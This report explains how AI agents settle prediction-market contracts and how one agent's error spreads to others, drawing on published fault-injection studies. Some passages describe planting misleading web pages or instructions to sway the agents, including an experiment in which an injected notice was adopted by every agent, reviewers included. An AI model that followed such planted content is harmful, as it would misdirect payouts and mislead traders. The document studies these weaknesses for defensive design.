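# How errors and manipulation spread through AI agents that settle prediction markets and make other consequential decisions

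## How a prediction market is settled and what AI agents do in it

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The contracts cover subjects such as elections, football matches, interest rates and the price of bitcoin. When the event is over, somebody has to decide what happened and pay the contracts accordingly. This step is called settlement, though many in the industry call it resolution. People or plain data feeds still settle most contracts. In the past few years, several companies have tried handing part of settlement to AI agents, which are language models with a role, instructions and often tools such as web search. The agents usually work as a multi-agent system, in which they pass work to one another or combine their answers.

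An agent that relies on another agent's work inherits its mistakes, and anyone who stands to gain from the outcome has a reason to corrupt what the agents read. Agents that assess insurance claims or screen job applications are exposed to both problems too. Prediction markets are a good place to study these problems because money changes hands on every answer and the answers stay on record.

### The contract and its rules

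Suppose a Yes contract on whether the US Federal Reserve will raise interest rates at its next meeting costs 62 cents. A trader who buys 100 contracts pays $62. If the Fed raises rates, each contract pays $1 and the trader collects $100, a gain of $38. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $62, and the $100 goes to whoever paid $38 for the 100 No contracts. Traders commonly read the price as a probability, here 62%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a Yale thesis (Kota, 2026), explains that anyone who believes the true chance is higher has an incentive to buy. All of this depends on the contract being settled correctly. A trader who forecasts the Fed's decision correctly can still lose the whole stake if the contract is settled with the wrong answer.

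The settlement rules, which are the text of the contract, determine what counts as Yes. On Polymarket, one of the two leading exchanges, the rules specify the source that determines the outcome, the earliest date the market can settle, and how edge cases are handled. The market's title only describes the question. If something unforeseen happens during trading, Polymarket may publish a clarification, but it cannot change the basic intent of the question.

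A market's rules sometimes fit events poorly. Kalshi, the other leading exchange, ran a market on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros." on an earnings call in January 2026. The executive said "Warner Brothers", and Kalshi settled the market as No, according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts*. Another contract turned on the day the 2025 US government shutdown ended, as shown on the Office of Personnel Management's website. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website changed on 13 November, and traders who had picked the 12th lost. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* describes both that case and the 2024 Venezuelan presidential election, where the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, observers alleged fraud, and it was unclear whether official information or credible reporting should decide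 the market.

So an agent that settles markets has to find out what happened and then work out how the rules apply to it. In the shutdown case, an agent that knew all the facts but relied on the signing date would have given the wrong answer.

### Three ways of settling

A market's oracle is the person, committee, vote or program whose answer triggers the payout. The simplest kind is a data feed. Polymarket uses one for its "up or down" markets, in which traders bet on whether an asset such as bitcoin will rise over a given hour. Chainlink, a company whose networks deliver outside data to blockchains, supplies an average price over a set window at the start of the hour and again at the end. Up wins if the final average equals or exceeds the opening one; otherwise Down wins. The same observations always produce the same result, and no one has to make a judgment. But this only works for questions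 that a number in a feed can answer.

Kalshi's own staff settle its markets. One employee enters the outcome and a second determines it independently, according to The Paypers, which cited a Bloomberg interview with co-founder Luana Lopes Lara. More complex cases, such as a Supreme Court ruling, go through a further review that can include the chief regulatory officer. Kota adds that the staff check outcomes against sources named in advance and that an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases. Because Kalshi is a federally regulated exchange, it is clear who is accountable for a decision. But traders have to trust one company, and Kota doubts that the arrangement can keep up with thousands of simultaneous markets.

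Polymarket uses UMA to settle most of its other questions. UMA is a blockchain protocol whose token holders make the final decision if a dispute reaches them. It runs an optimistic oracle, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone posts money to dispute it within a set time. Polymarket describes the procedure in four steps.

1. A proposer picks the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. A correct, undisputed proposal earns the bond back plus a reward. A wrong or premature one forfeits the bond.
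2. A two-hour challenge window opens. If nobody objects, the proposal stands and the market settles.
3. Anyone who disagrees can post a bond of the same size. That starts a second round, with a new proposal.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, the question goes to a vote of UMA token holders. A debate of 24 to 48 hours comes first, on the chat platform Discord, where people submit evidence. Voting takes about another 48 hours, and a market that goes this far needs four to six days in all.

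UMA weights each vote by the number of tokens the voter holds and fines voters who end up in the minority. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a May 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Mint, explains these rules and reports that some voters had money in the markets they were judging.

On many Polymarket markets, only whitelisted addresses can now propose a resolution, although Polymarket's description leaves this step open to anyone. UMA approved the change in August 2025 (The Block, *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*). Under UMA's published criteria, an address needs at least five proposals in the previous six months and an accuracy above 95% to qualify. Polymarket chooses which markets use the list. According to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025), 177 addresses were approved, and incorrect proposals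 fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in that month's markets may account for part of the drop.

Only 0.2% of contracts go to a vote, a Polymarket spokeswoman told the Journal. Nearly all the other markets that go through UMA settle on a single proposer's answer after a couple of hours in which nobody pays $750 to object. The lack of an objection is weaker evidence that the answer is right than a check would be. Nobody may have looked, and few people have a reason to look when a market has little money in it.

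### The chain of agents

An AI system that settles markets has to do roughly what a careful human proposer does, and designers tend to give each part of the work to a separate agent. One agent interprets the question, turning the settlement rules into a list of things to look up, with dates. Another searches the web or a database, and a third extracts the relevant facts from the results. These documents and extracts form the evidence packet on which the decision will rest. A judging agent compares the packet with the rules and answers Yes, No or, in more cautious designs, that the evidence is insufficient. A reviewer agent may then check that answer, or the system may run several judges and combine their answers. Finally, an ordinary program pays out. On Polymarket no human has to act at this step, because a UMA contract, audited by the security firm OpenZeppelin, relays the final result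 to the exchange's contracts, and holders of winning tokens can then redeem them for $1 each.

Edge AI Oracle, which the blockchain company Chaos Labs announced as an alpha release in November 2024, is an early and nearly complete example. *How Chaos Labs built a multi-agent system for resolution in prediction markets* (2024), a guest post by Chaos Labs on the blog of LangChain, whose software it used, lists six agents that work strictly in sequence. A research analyst reads the query and decides what data it needs. A web scraper fetches the pages, a third agent filters them for relevance and bias, and a report writer uses what is left to write a report with an initial answer. A summarizer shortens the report, and a classifier tests the summary against preset criteria. Chaos Labs also described a "council" of agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. For one election market,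 every member had to agree with more than 95% confidence.

In this design the final classifier works from a summary of a report on a filtered set of pages, so it cannot detect when the scraper misses a correction to a news story or the summarizer drops a date. Chaos Labs did not explain whether each council member runs the whole chain or all of them judge one shared report. If they share a report, a single bad page can mislead the entire council, and unanimity would then be little evidence that the answer is correct. The announcement included no accuracy figures.

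### How single-model systems have scored

Chainlink did publish figures, in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025). The paper describes a shorter chain built around one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first module rewrote each question with explicit dates, the next collected the full text of web pages cited by a search service such as Perplexity, and the last reasoned from that text to an answer. The researchers tested the system on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes and counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the recorded settlement. The system got 89.3% right and about 178 answers wrong. It scored 99.7% in sports, 85.0% in crypto and 84.3% in politics.

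The system's mistakes were concentrated in questions about time, such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, or whether an interest-rate rise came before or after a GDP report. News articles seldom give counts or the exact order of related events, so the pages a search returns often don't contain the answer. Vass and colleagues found that adding explicit dates to the question helped.

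The 89.3% figure may be too high. The test used only markets with more than $100,000 in trading, which tend to concern events that the press covered heavily. Vass and colleagues also describe no step to exclude outcomes that might have been in GPT-4o's training data, so the model could have reproduced some answers from that data instead of working them out. The overall figure also depends on the mix of questions. With the same score in each category, a set made up half of sports and half of politics would give 92%, and a set with 85% sports would give 97%.

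Published accounts of UMA's own experiment, the Optimistic Truth Bot, disagree with one another. Kota gives its accuracy as approximately 90%, and other accounts give 78%. Both trace back to UMA (2025), which announced "upwards of 90% accuracy" in the summary of its post of June 2025 and reported about 78% across all market types further down, after more than 3,000 markets. The bot reached 95% once UMA left out markets that ended in a 50:50 split or in the verdict "too early". For the whole job, the figure is 78%. (An earlier prototype had managed about 60%, according to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025).)

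UMA attributes the gap between 78% and 95% to caution, since it designed the bot to avoid any answer that it could not fully defend. This explanation has some merit, because a needless wait only delays traders, while a wrong Yes or No loses them money, though UMA did not report how many of the misses were of each kind. But knowing when to answer is a large part of a proposer's work. By UMA's count, more than 80% of disputes concern proposals that came too early, so the 95% leaves out one of the job's main difficulties. Accuracy also varied with the type of question. Even without the too-early cases, the bot scored 72% on "mention markets", which depend on whether or how often a speaker uses a particular word, compared with 99.3% on sports and asset prices.

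The bot's design, which UMA (2025) described in a later post, affects how to read its scores. A router sorts each question by type. For prices and sports results, one solver writes a short program that fetches the number directly from an exchange or a sports-data service. For everything else, another solver searches the web through Perplexity. An overseer then checks the answer and can send it back with a hint about what went wrong. After four failed rounds, it marks the market as too early, waits five minutes and starts again. The overseer also marks an answer as unsafe if the live market price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome. The bot starts work only after a human has made a proposal. Unlike a system working alone, it therefore has hints about what the traders believe and that somebody thinks the evidence is available.

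a lower score without them.

Kota took more care to avoid contamination. The test used 1,189 Kalshi questions that closed in May 2025 or later, a date chosen to fall after the models' training data ended. Every model received the same packet of up to ten web sources, none published later than a day after the market settled. The best single model, DeepSeek V3, got 82.4% right, compared with 59% for always answering No. Combining three models added only about one percentage point.

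UMA compares its results with the record of human proposers, 98.2% of whose proposals went undisputed. UMA's results measure how often answers matched the final settlement, while the human figure measures how often nobody objected, but a gap that large is unlikely to come from this difference alone. All of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken, so the scores are better evidence of where agents had difficulty then than of the limits on what they can do now.

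### What is in use

Kalshi has an agent called Harrison, which runs on Anthropic's Claude. It works mostly before trading starts, when it reviews draft contracts, flags wording that could be ambiguous, and recommends changes or one of more than 500 templates. The founders once recruited debate graduates from Yale for this work. People still decide how markets settle, but after two employees have entered their determinations, Harrison checks whether both match its own suggested answer, according to The Paypers. The check adds less if the employees see Harrison's suggestion before they enter their determinations, because their answers are then no longer independent of it or of each other.

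When UMA last described its bot, in July 2025, the bot only posted recommendations on X alongside the human proposers and staked no money on them.

Delphi, an application on the Gensyn blockchain network, uses AI models to settle markets. There is little public evidence of how well they do this. *AI models ‘limit’ human bias in prediction market settlement process* (Bulusu, 2026) reports the view of FalconX, a digital-asset firm, that Delphi can make settlement more predictable and reduce bias from human interpretation. More predictable settlement is not necessarily more accurate, because a model could make the same mistake every time.

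Gensyn's case for the general approach is more worked out. In the design that Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* proposes, a language model gives the first answer, with its weights and prompt fixed before the market opens. Token holders can overturn the answer, as at UMA, but only with a supermajority α instead of a simple majority. Suppose the model errs with probability ε and everyone except an attacker votes honestly. When the model is right, the attacker needs a share α of the votes to overturn it. When the model is wrong, the attacker only has to block the correction, which takes a share of 1 − α. Gensyn defines the system's vulnerability as the larger of two quantities:

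(1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα

Each of the two quantities is the chance that an opportunity for the attack arises, multiplied by how easy the attack then is. Raising the threshold α reduces the first and increases the second. They are equal when α = 1 − ε, where ε is the model's error rate, and the vulnerability is then ε(1 − ε). For a model that errs 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is just under 5%. If people with money on the outcome can influence the first answer, the designer can no longer treat ε as fixed. The best threshold is then 50%, and the vulnerability is also 50%.

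The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. With a 95% threshold, anyone holding slightly more than 5% of the votes can keep a wrong answer in place. An average error rate is also a poor guide to the error rate in the market an attacker would choose. In Chainlink's test, most errors were outside sports, and a rate of about 15% in politics or crypto would require a different threshold from the one that suits football. Gensyn concedes that models err in learnable patterns and recommends auditing them on past questions. The argument also assumes that traders' positions don't influence the model's answer. That would be false for UMA's overseer, which consults the market price, and may be false for a model that reads the open web if a trader can plant a page there.

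### The money involved, and settlement as a test case

Prediction markets have grown quickly, but headline figures can overstate the money involved. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026), an AI-written summary of data from a16z crypto, whose parent firm has invested in Kalshi, gives a notional volume of $123.6 billion for October 2026. Notional volume counts every contract at the $1 it might pay, even one bought for two cents. Traders paid $22.7 billion for contracts that month. Open interest, the value of contracts still awaiting an outcome, was $3.1 billion. This is probably the nearest measure of how much money depends on settlement at any one time. It was $1.6 billion in the summer, according to a16z crypto's *Charts*.

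Most of the trading is on sport. Sports contracts and parlays, which combine several bets into one, made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days to 20 November 2026, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%. These figures come from UA.News' *Institutional trading volumes on prediction market platform Kalshi rose 4,124%*, which relays a Fortune report. Politics is smaller but still substantial. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center, counted $2.7 billion of trading on the US midterm elections, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections.

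Settlement is a practical task for research on AI agents. Kota points out that, unlike forecasting, it concerns an event that has already happened, so the task is closer to checking a fact than to estimating a probability. Thousands of past markets have written rules and a recorded outcome, so a researcher can run a chain of agents on them and count the mistakes. The attackers are also real, and the sums at stake are public. Older financial markets have a similar problem. Credit default swaps pay out when a borrower defaults, and committees of large market participants vote on whether a default has occurred. As a16z crypto notes, critics have complained of opacity and conflicts of interest there too.

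Settlement differs from most consequential decisions in other ways. The answer is nearly always Yes or No, and the rules are written before the event. Most of the volume is on matches whose results nobody disputes, so a system's average accuracy can hide poor performance on disputed cases. The recorded outcome is whatever the oracle decided, so where Kalshi's staff or UMA's voters got a case wrong, an agent that got it right is counted as wrong. Polymarket's procedure also includes a pause before payment, when a stranger can earn money by spotting an error. Rejected job applicants and insurance claimants seldom have anyone with that incentive checking the decision.

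## How one agent's mistake passes through the others

Most agents in a chain get their information about the event only from what earlier agents wrote. If an earlier agent misreads a source, the next one can reason correctly and still give the wrong answer. Error propagation is the spread of one agent's mistake to the outputs of agents that rely on it. Researchers have measured it mainly in other kinds of work, such as writing financial reports or planning moves in a game, so their results only partly apply to settlement.

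### An invented case: the revised payroll figure

In an invented example, a contract resolves to Yes if the first published figure for US job growth in a certain month exceeds 100,000. The first figure is 112,000, so the correct answer is Yes. The government later revises it to 87,000, and by the time the agents settle the market, the main table on the official website shows only the revised figure.

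The search agent finds the table, and the extracting agent writes in the evidence packet that payrolls rose by 87,000 according to the official source. This is true of the revised series, but the packet doesn't show that the number is a revision.

The judging agent compares 87,000 with 100,000 and answers No. The checker receives the same packet and confirms that 87,000 is below 100,000. It may open the official page, but that also shows 87,000. It would catch the mistake only if it noticed that the rules call for the first published figure and looked up the original press release. The payout program then pays $1 on every No contract. With 50,000 contracts outstanding, $50,000 goes to the wrong side.

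On a real exchange, something outside the chain of agents might still stop the payout. Traders who saw 112,000 announced would have pushed the price of Yes close to $1, so an overseer like UMA's would flag the No answer. On Polymarket, a trader could also dispute it. Both safeguards work only if someone has learned the number from another source.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Take a chain of five steps, each right 98% of the time, with mistakes at different steps independent of one another. The chance that all five are right is

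0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.904

About one settlement in ten contains a mistake, although each step looks reliable on its own. For 98% of settlements to be free of mistakes, each step would have to be right about 99.6% of the time.

The same multiplication applies to checks. Suppose 200 of 10,000 settlements (2%) start from a misreading like the one in the payroll case. If two independent checks each catch half of the errors that reach them, 200 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50 errors reach payout. But if the second check catches only 10% of what the first missed, 200 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 90 do.

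A designer could easily overlook this difference because the second check might still catch half of the 200 errors when tested alone. It would catch 90 of the 100 that the first check catches, but only 10 of the 100 that the first check misses. When each check catches half of the errors, the number that get past both can be anything from 0, if each catches exactly what the other misses, to 100, if both catch the same errors.

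The simple product also doesn't account for mistakes that leave the answer unchanged or that a later agent corrects. For example, if the extracting agent had misread 112,000 as 118,000, the answer would still have been Yes. The share of correct settlements can therefore be higher than 90%.

Amplification works in the other direction. One wrong statement can lead to several more, or settle several contracts at once.

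Suppose a shared cause makes all five steps fail on the same 2% of cases. For example, a news site might publish a wrong result that every agent relies on. The chain is then free of mistakes 98% of the time, compared with about 90% if the steps failed independently. But no later step can correct the errors in the remaining 2%, because the later steps are wrong on those cases too.

### Errors planted in financial reports

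Researchers usually measure the size of these effects through fault injection, which means planting errors at chosen points and recording what happens downstream. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Researchers also know where a planted error began and what the correct value was, but planted errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own.

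Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, built a framework of this kind for multi-agent systems. One of their reasons was that agents coordinate in ordinary language, so a mistake in meaning can spread without triggering the exceptions that software raises when it breaks. In the payroll case, 87,000 is as valid an input as 112,000, so the program runs normally. The mistake can then be caught only by an agent that questions what it receives, which doesn't happen under blind trust, where an agent builds on another agent's output without checking it.

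In *The Hallucination Snowball*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Singh and Pawar (2026) tracked planted errors through a chain of four agents designed to trust earlier agents' work blindly. A Researcher copied figures from company filings, and an Analyst computed changes and ratios from them. A Writer turned the results into a report of 300 to 500 words, which a Reviewer checked for consistency without seeing the filings. All four agents ran on GPT-4o mini. The 140 questions came from FinanceBench, which pairs questions about US company filings with expert answers. After the Researcher finished, a program altered 346 numbers, changing dollar amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

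Singh and Pawar illustrate the effect with Boeing's costs. A false figure of $71.2 billion replaces the true $63.1 billion. The Analyst agent uses it to calculate an 8.3% increase, the Writer explains the increase by supply-chain disruption, and the Reviewer approves the paragraph, which is well reasoned but based on the false figure.

They then tried two ways of detecting the planted errors in each agent's text. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings, and a program compared the numbers with reference data.

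| Text examined | GPT-4o found | Number-matching program found | At least one of them found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most sharply when the Analyst turned raw figures into calculations. By the end of the chain, both methods missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%). Singh and Pawar count all 82 as surviving undetected, which may overstate how many survived, since an altered number can also drop out of the text. In a second chain, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 39% of the altered numbers were missing from the final report even though nothing had checked them.

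Singh and Pawar measured the escape rates in this second chain by placing a number-matching check after each of the first three agents. Each check passed a correction along with any number it flagged. The check after the Researcher failed to flag 24.6% of the planted errors. This escape rate was 48.3% after the Analyst and 89.3% after the Writer. Multiplying the three rates predicts that 10.6% of the errors will survive, but 16.2% were still in the final report. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to rounding and changes in how the agents wrote the numbers.

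The checks overlapped far more than that gap suggests. The check after the Researcher flagged 261 of the 266 errors that the three caught together. Of the 85 errors it missed, the two later checks caught only five, or about 6%, which is even worse than the 10% in the invented arithmetic. Independent checks with the same escape rates would have caught about 48. All three checks were the same program working from the same reference data, so if it failed to match a number once, it would probably fail again.

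The 89.3% is a share of all 346 errors, but only 24.6% of the altered numbers were still in the text when the Writer finished, so the check flagged perhaps four in ten of the errors it could have found. In the first chain, where no earlier check had removed anything, the matching program found 65.0% of the errors in the Writer's text. The experiments support the view that errors are much harder to detect in the prose than in the raw figures, but not Singh and Pawar's claim that errors become nearly impossible to recover once they are in a narrative.

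Better models caught more errors, but not all of them. When Singh and Pawar asked different models to find the errors in the Researcher's text, where they are easiest to spot, detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5. The models did better on percentages than on dollar amounts, because a company's costs can be wrong by 13% and still look reasonable, as can a figure like 87,000 new jobs. Even a very capable model has little reason to doubt such numbers without the source.

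Some settlement chains have stages similar to those used to write financial reports. Chaos Labs' design, for example, has a report writer and a summarizer between the web pages and the final classifier. A judge that compares the extracted number directly with the threshold avoids those stages, so the number stays as easy to check as it was at the start.

### When later agents repair the answer

Each agent in that experiment saw only its predecessor's text. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) gave later agents the original question and everything the earlier agents had written. GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B wrote on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes, in 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three. The researchers split each text into single claims and scored how far each claim departed from a set of reference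 facts, using a similarity measure combined with a language model's judgment. A score of 0 means no hallucination.

In the chains of three, errors shrank as the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Of the claims that Jamshidi and colleagues followed from one agent to the next, the receiving agent corrected 35.2% and weakened another 19.4%. It preserved the hallucination in 21.3% of cases and made it worse in 7.3%.

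However, factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because agents deleted 11.4% of the claims and "overcorrected" 3.8%, meaning they damaged or removed something true. Deleting a doubtful claim can improve an essay, but it helps a settlement chain much less because the judge cannot decide the market without the payroll figure.

Another problem with the headline comparison is that some of the improvement may reflect the difference between GPT-5.3 and Llama. GPT-5.3's average score matches the average for all first agents, and Llama's score matches that of the last agents in chains of three, so evidently GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama always went third. A further test with other orders suggests that the sequence itself also helped. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, well below the score of about 0.42 that GPT-5.3 got when it went first.

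The subject matter probably made recovery easier too. A model can correct another agent's mistake about photosynthesis using what it learned in training, but it usually can't do this when settling a contract on last month's payroll figure, which was published after its training ended. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe tests with planted errors and with chains of five and seven agents, but they give no results for them. Their reported results show that agents can correct errors when they have the original question and some independent knowledge. Agents settling a contract would need access to the original sources in place of that knowledge.

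### The shape of the network

How far an error travels also depends on which agents read one another's work. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) represents a system as a dependency graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow from each agent to any agent that takes its output as input. The paper compares three shapes in six popular software frameworks. In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next. In a star, a central agent, or hub, directs the workers. In a mesh, the agents broadcast to one another.

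Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the instructions of the agent that first received work, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In the chains, the error spread one agent at a time. In the stars, it reached the workers as soon as the hub accepted it, and in the meshes it reached nearly every agent within three message steps. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including those in reviewer and quality-control roles.

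The model behind these results resembles a model of an epidemic. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the error in round t. In the next round it is

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

Here δ is the chance that an agent drops the error, and β is the chance that a colleague who relies on it passes it on in one round. The product runs over the colleagues whose work agent i reads, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them passes the error on to agent i, assuming each attempt is independent.

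The experiments gave a fitted β, the chance that an agent adopts the error from one message, of 0.92 in the chain and 0.37 in the mesh. Each message was less persuasive in the mesh, but agents there received more of them. An agent in the mesh that reads messages from three other agents, all relying on the error, has a 1 − 0.63³ ≈ 75% chance of adopting it in that round. The fitted δ, the rate at which agents give up the error, was never above 0.025, so agents hardly ever gave it up once they had adopted it.

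In the model, a small error tends to grow at first if βρ > δ, where ρ, the graph's spectral radius, measures how strongly messages feed back through the network. For four agents that all read one another, ρ is 3, and with the mesh's fitted values βρ is 1.11, far above δ. If messages run only forward, as in most settlement chains, ρ is zero and the condition is never met, even though an error can still travel all the way to the payout. For such a chain, multiplying the chances that the error passes at each hand-over is more useful. With a 92% chance at each of four hand-overs, an error by the first of five agents would reach the last about 72% of the time if every agent read its predecessor once.

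The experiment probably overstates how easily an ordinary misreading spreads, because the notice was part of an agent's instructions, which developers train agents to follow. Xie and colleagues also inserted a bare false claim through ordinary messages, in tasks that covered data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge, but not market settlement. The claim reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in most settings, but in 46.7% of runs on the mathematics tasks with one framework, MetaGPT.

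An error spread much further when it started at the hub than when it started with a worker. A hub can filter out its workers' mistakes, but it passes its own to every other agent. In LangGraph, one of the two star-shaped frameworks, 100% of agents adopted an error from the hub, compared with 9.7% for an error from a worker. In CrewAI, the other, the figures were 100% and 15.9%.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* reports tests of six systems on four types of task, with some agents deliberately made faulty. Performance fell by only 5.5% in a hierarchical structure, where one agent directs two others that also talk to each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other structures. The 5.5% is an average, and the loss can be much larger when the faulty agent is the one in charge.

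In settlement, the evidence packet is often the hub, even if no agent has the title of manager. When five judges read the same packet, an extraction mistake like the payroll error reaches all five, while a mistake by one judge affects only that judge's answer.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse with time. Agents had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work when the researchers intervened at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when they intervened at step 6. A late correction therefore leaves more to clean up. But contaminated work would pile up in any system that nobody corrected, so the result doesn't show that agents resist late corrections more strongly.

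*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested groups in which some members are unreliable and found that agents built on language models were more reliable than traditional agents across various network shapes. The traditional agents are simpler programs, so this comparison doesn't show whether several language models are safer than one.

### What the 17-fold figure measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger number. The study tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement of agents, with the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. It reports that "independent" agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. The 17.2 figure does not necessarily mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers.

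Kim and colleagues define the "trace-level" factors of 17.2 and 4.4 as a measure of the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, which they estimate from the text the agents produce while working. Neither factor could be a ratio of failure rates, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, and even a system that failed every task would fail less than twice as often. For wrong answers, they use a separate ratio, the multi-agent system's failure rate divided by a single agent's, and put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Dividing the average failure rates gives somewhat lower values.

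| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct contact | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The word "independent" adds to the confusion. These agents exchange no messages, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them, so no agent can pass a mistake to another. Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe individual mistakes as cascading to the final output. Their design tests the effect of having nothing to catch a mistake before it enters the result. After they controlled for other features of the arrangements, the trace-level factor on its own had no statistically significant relation to performance.

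The figures have nonetheless begun to appear in discussions of failure probabilities. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if agents work on separate subtasks and make independent errors, the chance of overall failure divided by a single agent's chance of error cannot exceed the number of agents. It cites 17.2 and 4.4 alongside this theorem, although they don't measure that ratio.

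The results depended on the type of task much more than the table shows. Every multi-agent arrangement did better than a single agent at financial analysis, by 57 to 81%, and worse at planning in a version of the game Minecraft, by 39 to 70%. Kim and colleagues explain this by whether agents can work on parts of a task in parallel or must wait for one another. Of their tasks, web research is the most like settling a market. On it, independent agents scored 35% lower than a single agent, agents that debated scored 9% higher, and agents with a central coordinator scored almost the same.

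### Failures that nobody planted

Experiments with planted errors show how a mistake spreads, but not how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary use. To study that, researchers examine records of systems that failed without planted errors. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, lists these groups as problems in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification of the result.

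The payroll case could belong in any of these groups. The designer gave the extracting agent no field for the edition of a figure, the extracting agent left out information the judge needed, and the checker verified the comparison but not the number's origin. MAST helps describe such a failure, but counting failures by type can make each one seem to have a single cause.

In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, a researcher's reading of this literature, Meiklejohn (2026) describes failures between agents as the hardest to fix. Developers can often repair a badly specified role by rewriting its instructions, but Meiklejohn thinks that getting one agent to anticipate what another will need to know takes changes to the system's structure. The payroll case fits this view. Telling the extracting agent to be careful would help little, because it copied the number accurately. Adding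 a required field stating whether the number is a first release or a revision would help more.

Kim and colleagues counted the errors that arose in their runs without being planted. Agents failed to mention a fact they had already established at rates of 15.8 to 25.2% in the baseline runs and 24.1% in the independent arrangement, but 8.3% with a central coordinator. Such an omission can turn "revised to 87,000" into "87,000". Coordination also introduced mistakes, such as misunderstood messages and conflicts over who does what, at a rate of 1.8% with a coordinator alone and 12.4% when agents could also contact one another directly. The tasks ranged from office work to software repair, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a settlement chain would drop a date or a qualifier.

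### After the payout

A wrong number flips the settlement of every contract whose threshold lies between it and the true number, and those wrong settlements can mislead people and programs outside the system that made them. Suppose the exchange in the payroll case lists six contracts on the same figure, with thresholds of 50,000, 75,000, 90,000, 100,000, 110,000 and 125,000. If the agents use the extracted 87,000 for all of them, the contracts at 90,000, 100,000 and 110,000 settle wrongly and the other three settle correctly. The six answers are consistent with one another, so checking them for contradictions would not reveal the error.

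A wrong settlement also affects parlays that include the same question. If an agent wrongly rules that payrolls did not exceed 100,000, a parlay that pays only if payrolls exceed 100,000 and the Federal Reserve leaves interest rates unchanged will lose, whatever the Fed does.

Trading agents may then treat the settled answer as a fact about the economy. An agent might put the chance of an interest-rate cut at 60% after weak job growth and 35% after strong growth. If the payroll contract wrongly settles as No, indicating weak growth, the agent buys 1,000 contracts on a cut at 50 cents each and expects to gain $100 on average. With the correct payroll figure, it would have valued the contracts at 35 cents each and expected the same purchase to lose $150 on average. Its purchases also push up the price, which other agents may read as evidence that a cut has become more likely.

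The record of a mistaken settlement can mislead agents long after the market has closed. Singh and Pawar recommend checking facts before an agent writes them to a shared memory, because any error will pass to every agent that reads the memory later. A public archive of settled markets acts as a shared memory for any agent that looks up past outcomes there.

None of these experiments followed an error from a settled contract into other markets, so the size of the effect is unknown. It would probably be small for payroll figures. The original figure of 112,000 was in the news, and traders who remembered it could profit by selling rate-cut contracts to the misinformed agent. Their sales would push the price back down. The danger is greater in small markets on obscure events, where the settlement may be the only public statement of what happened.

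## Why a vote among several models can repeat the same mistake

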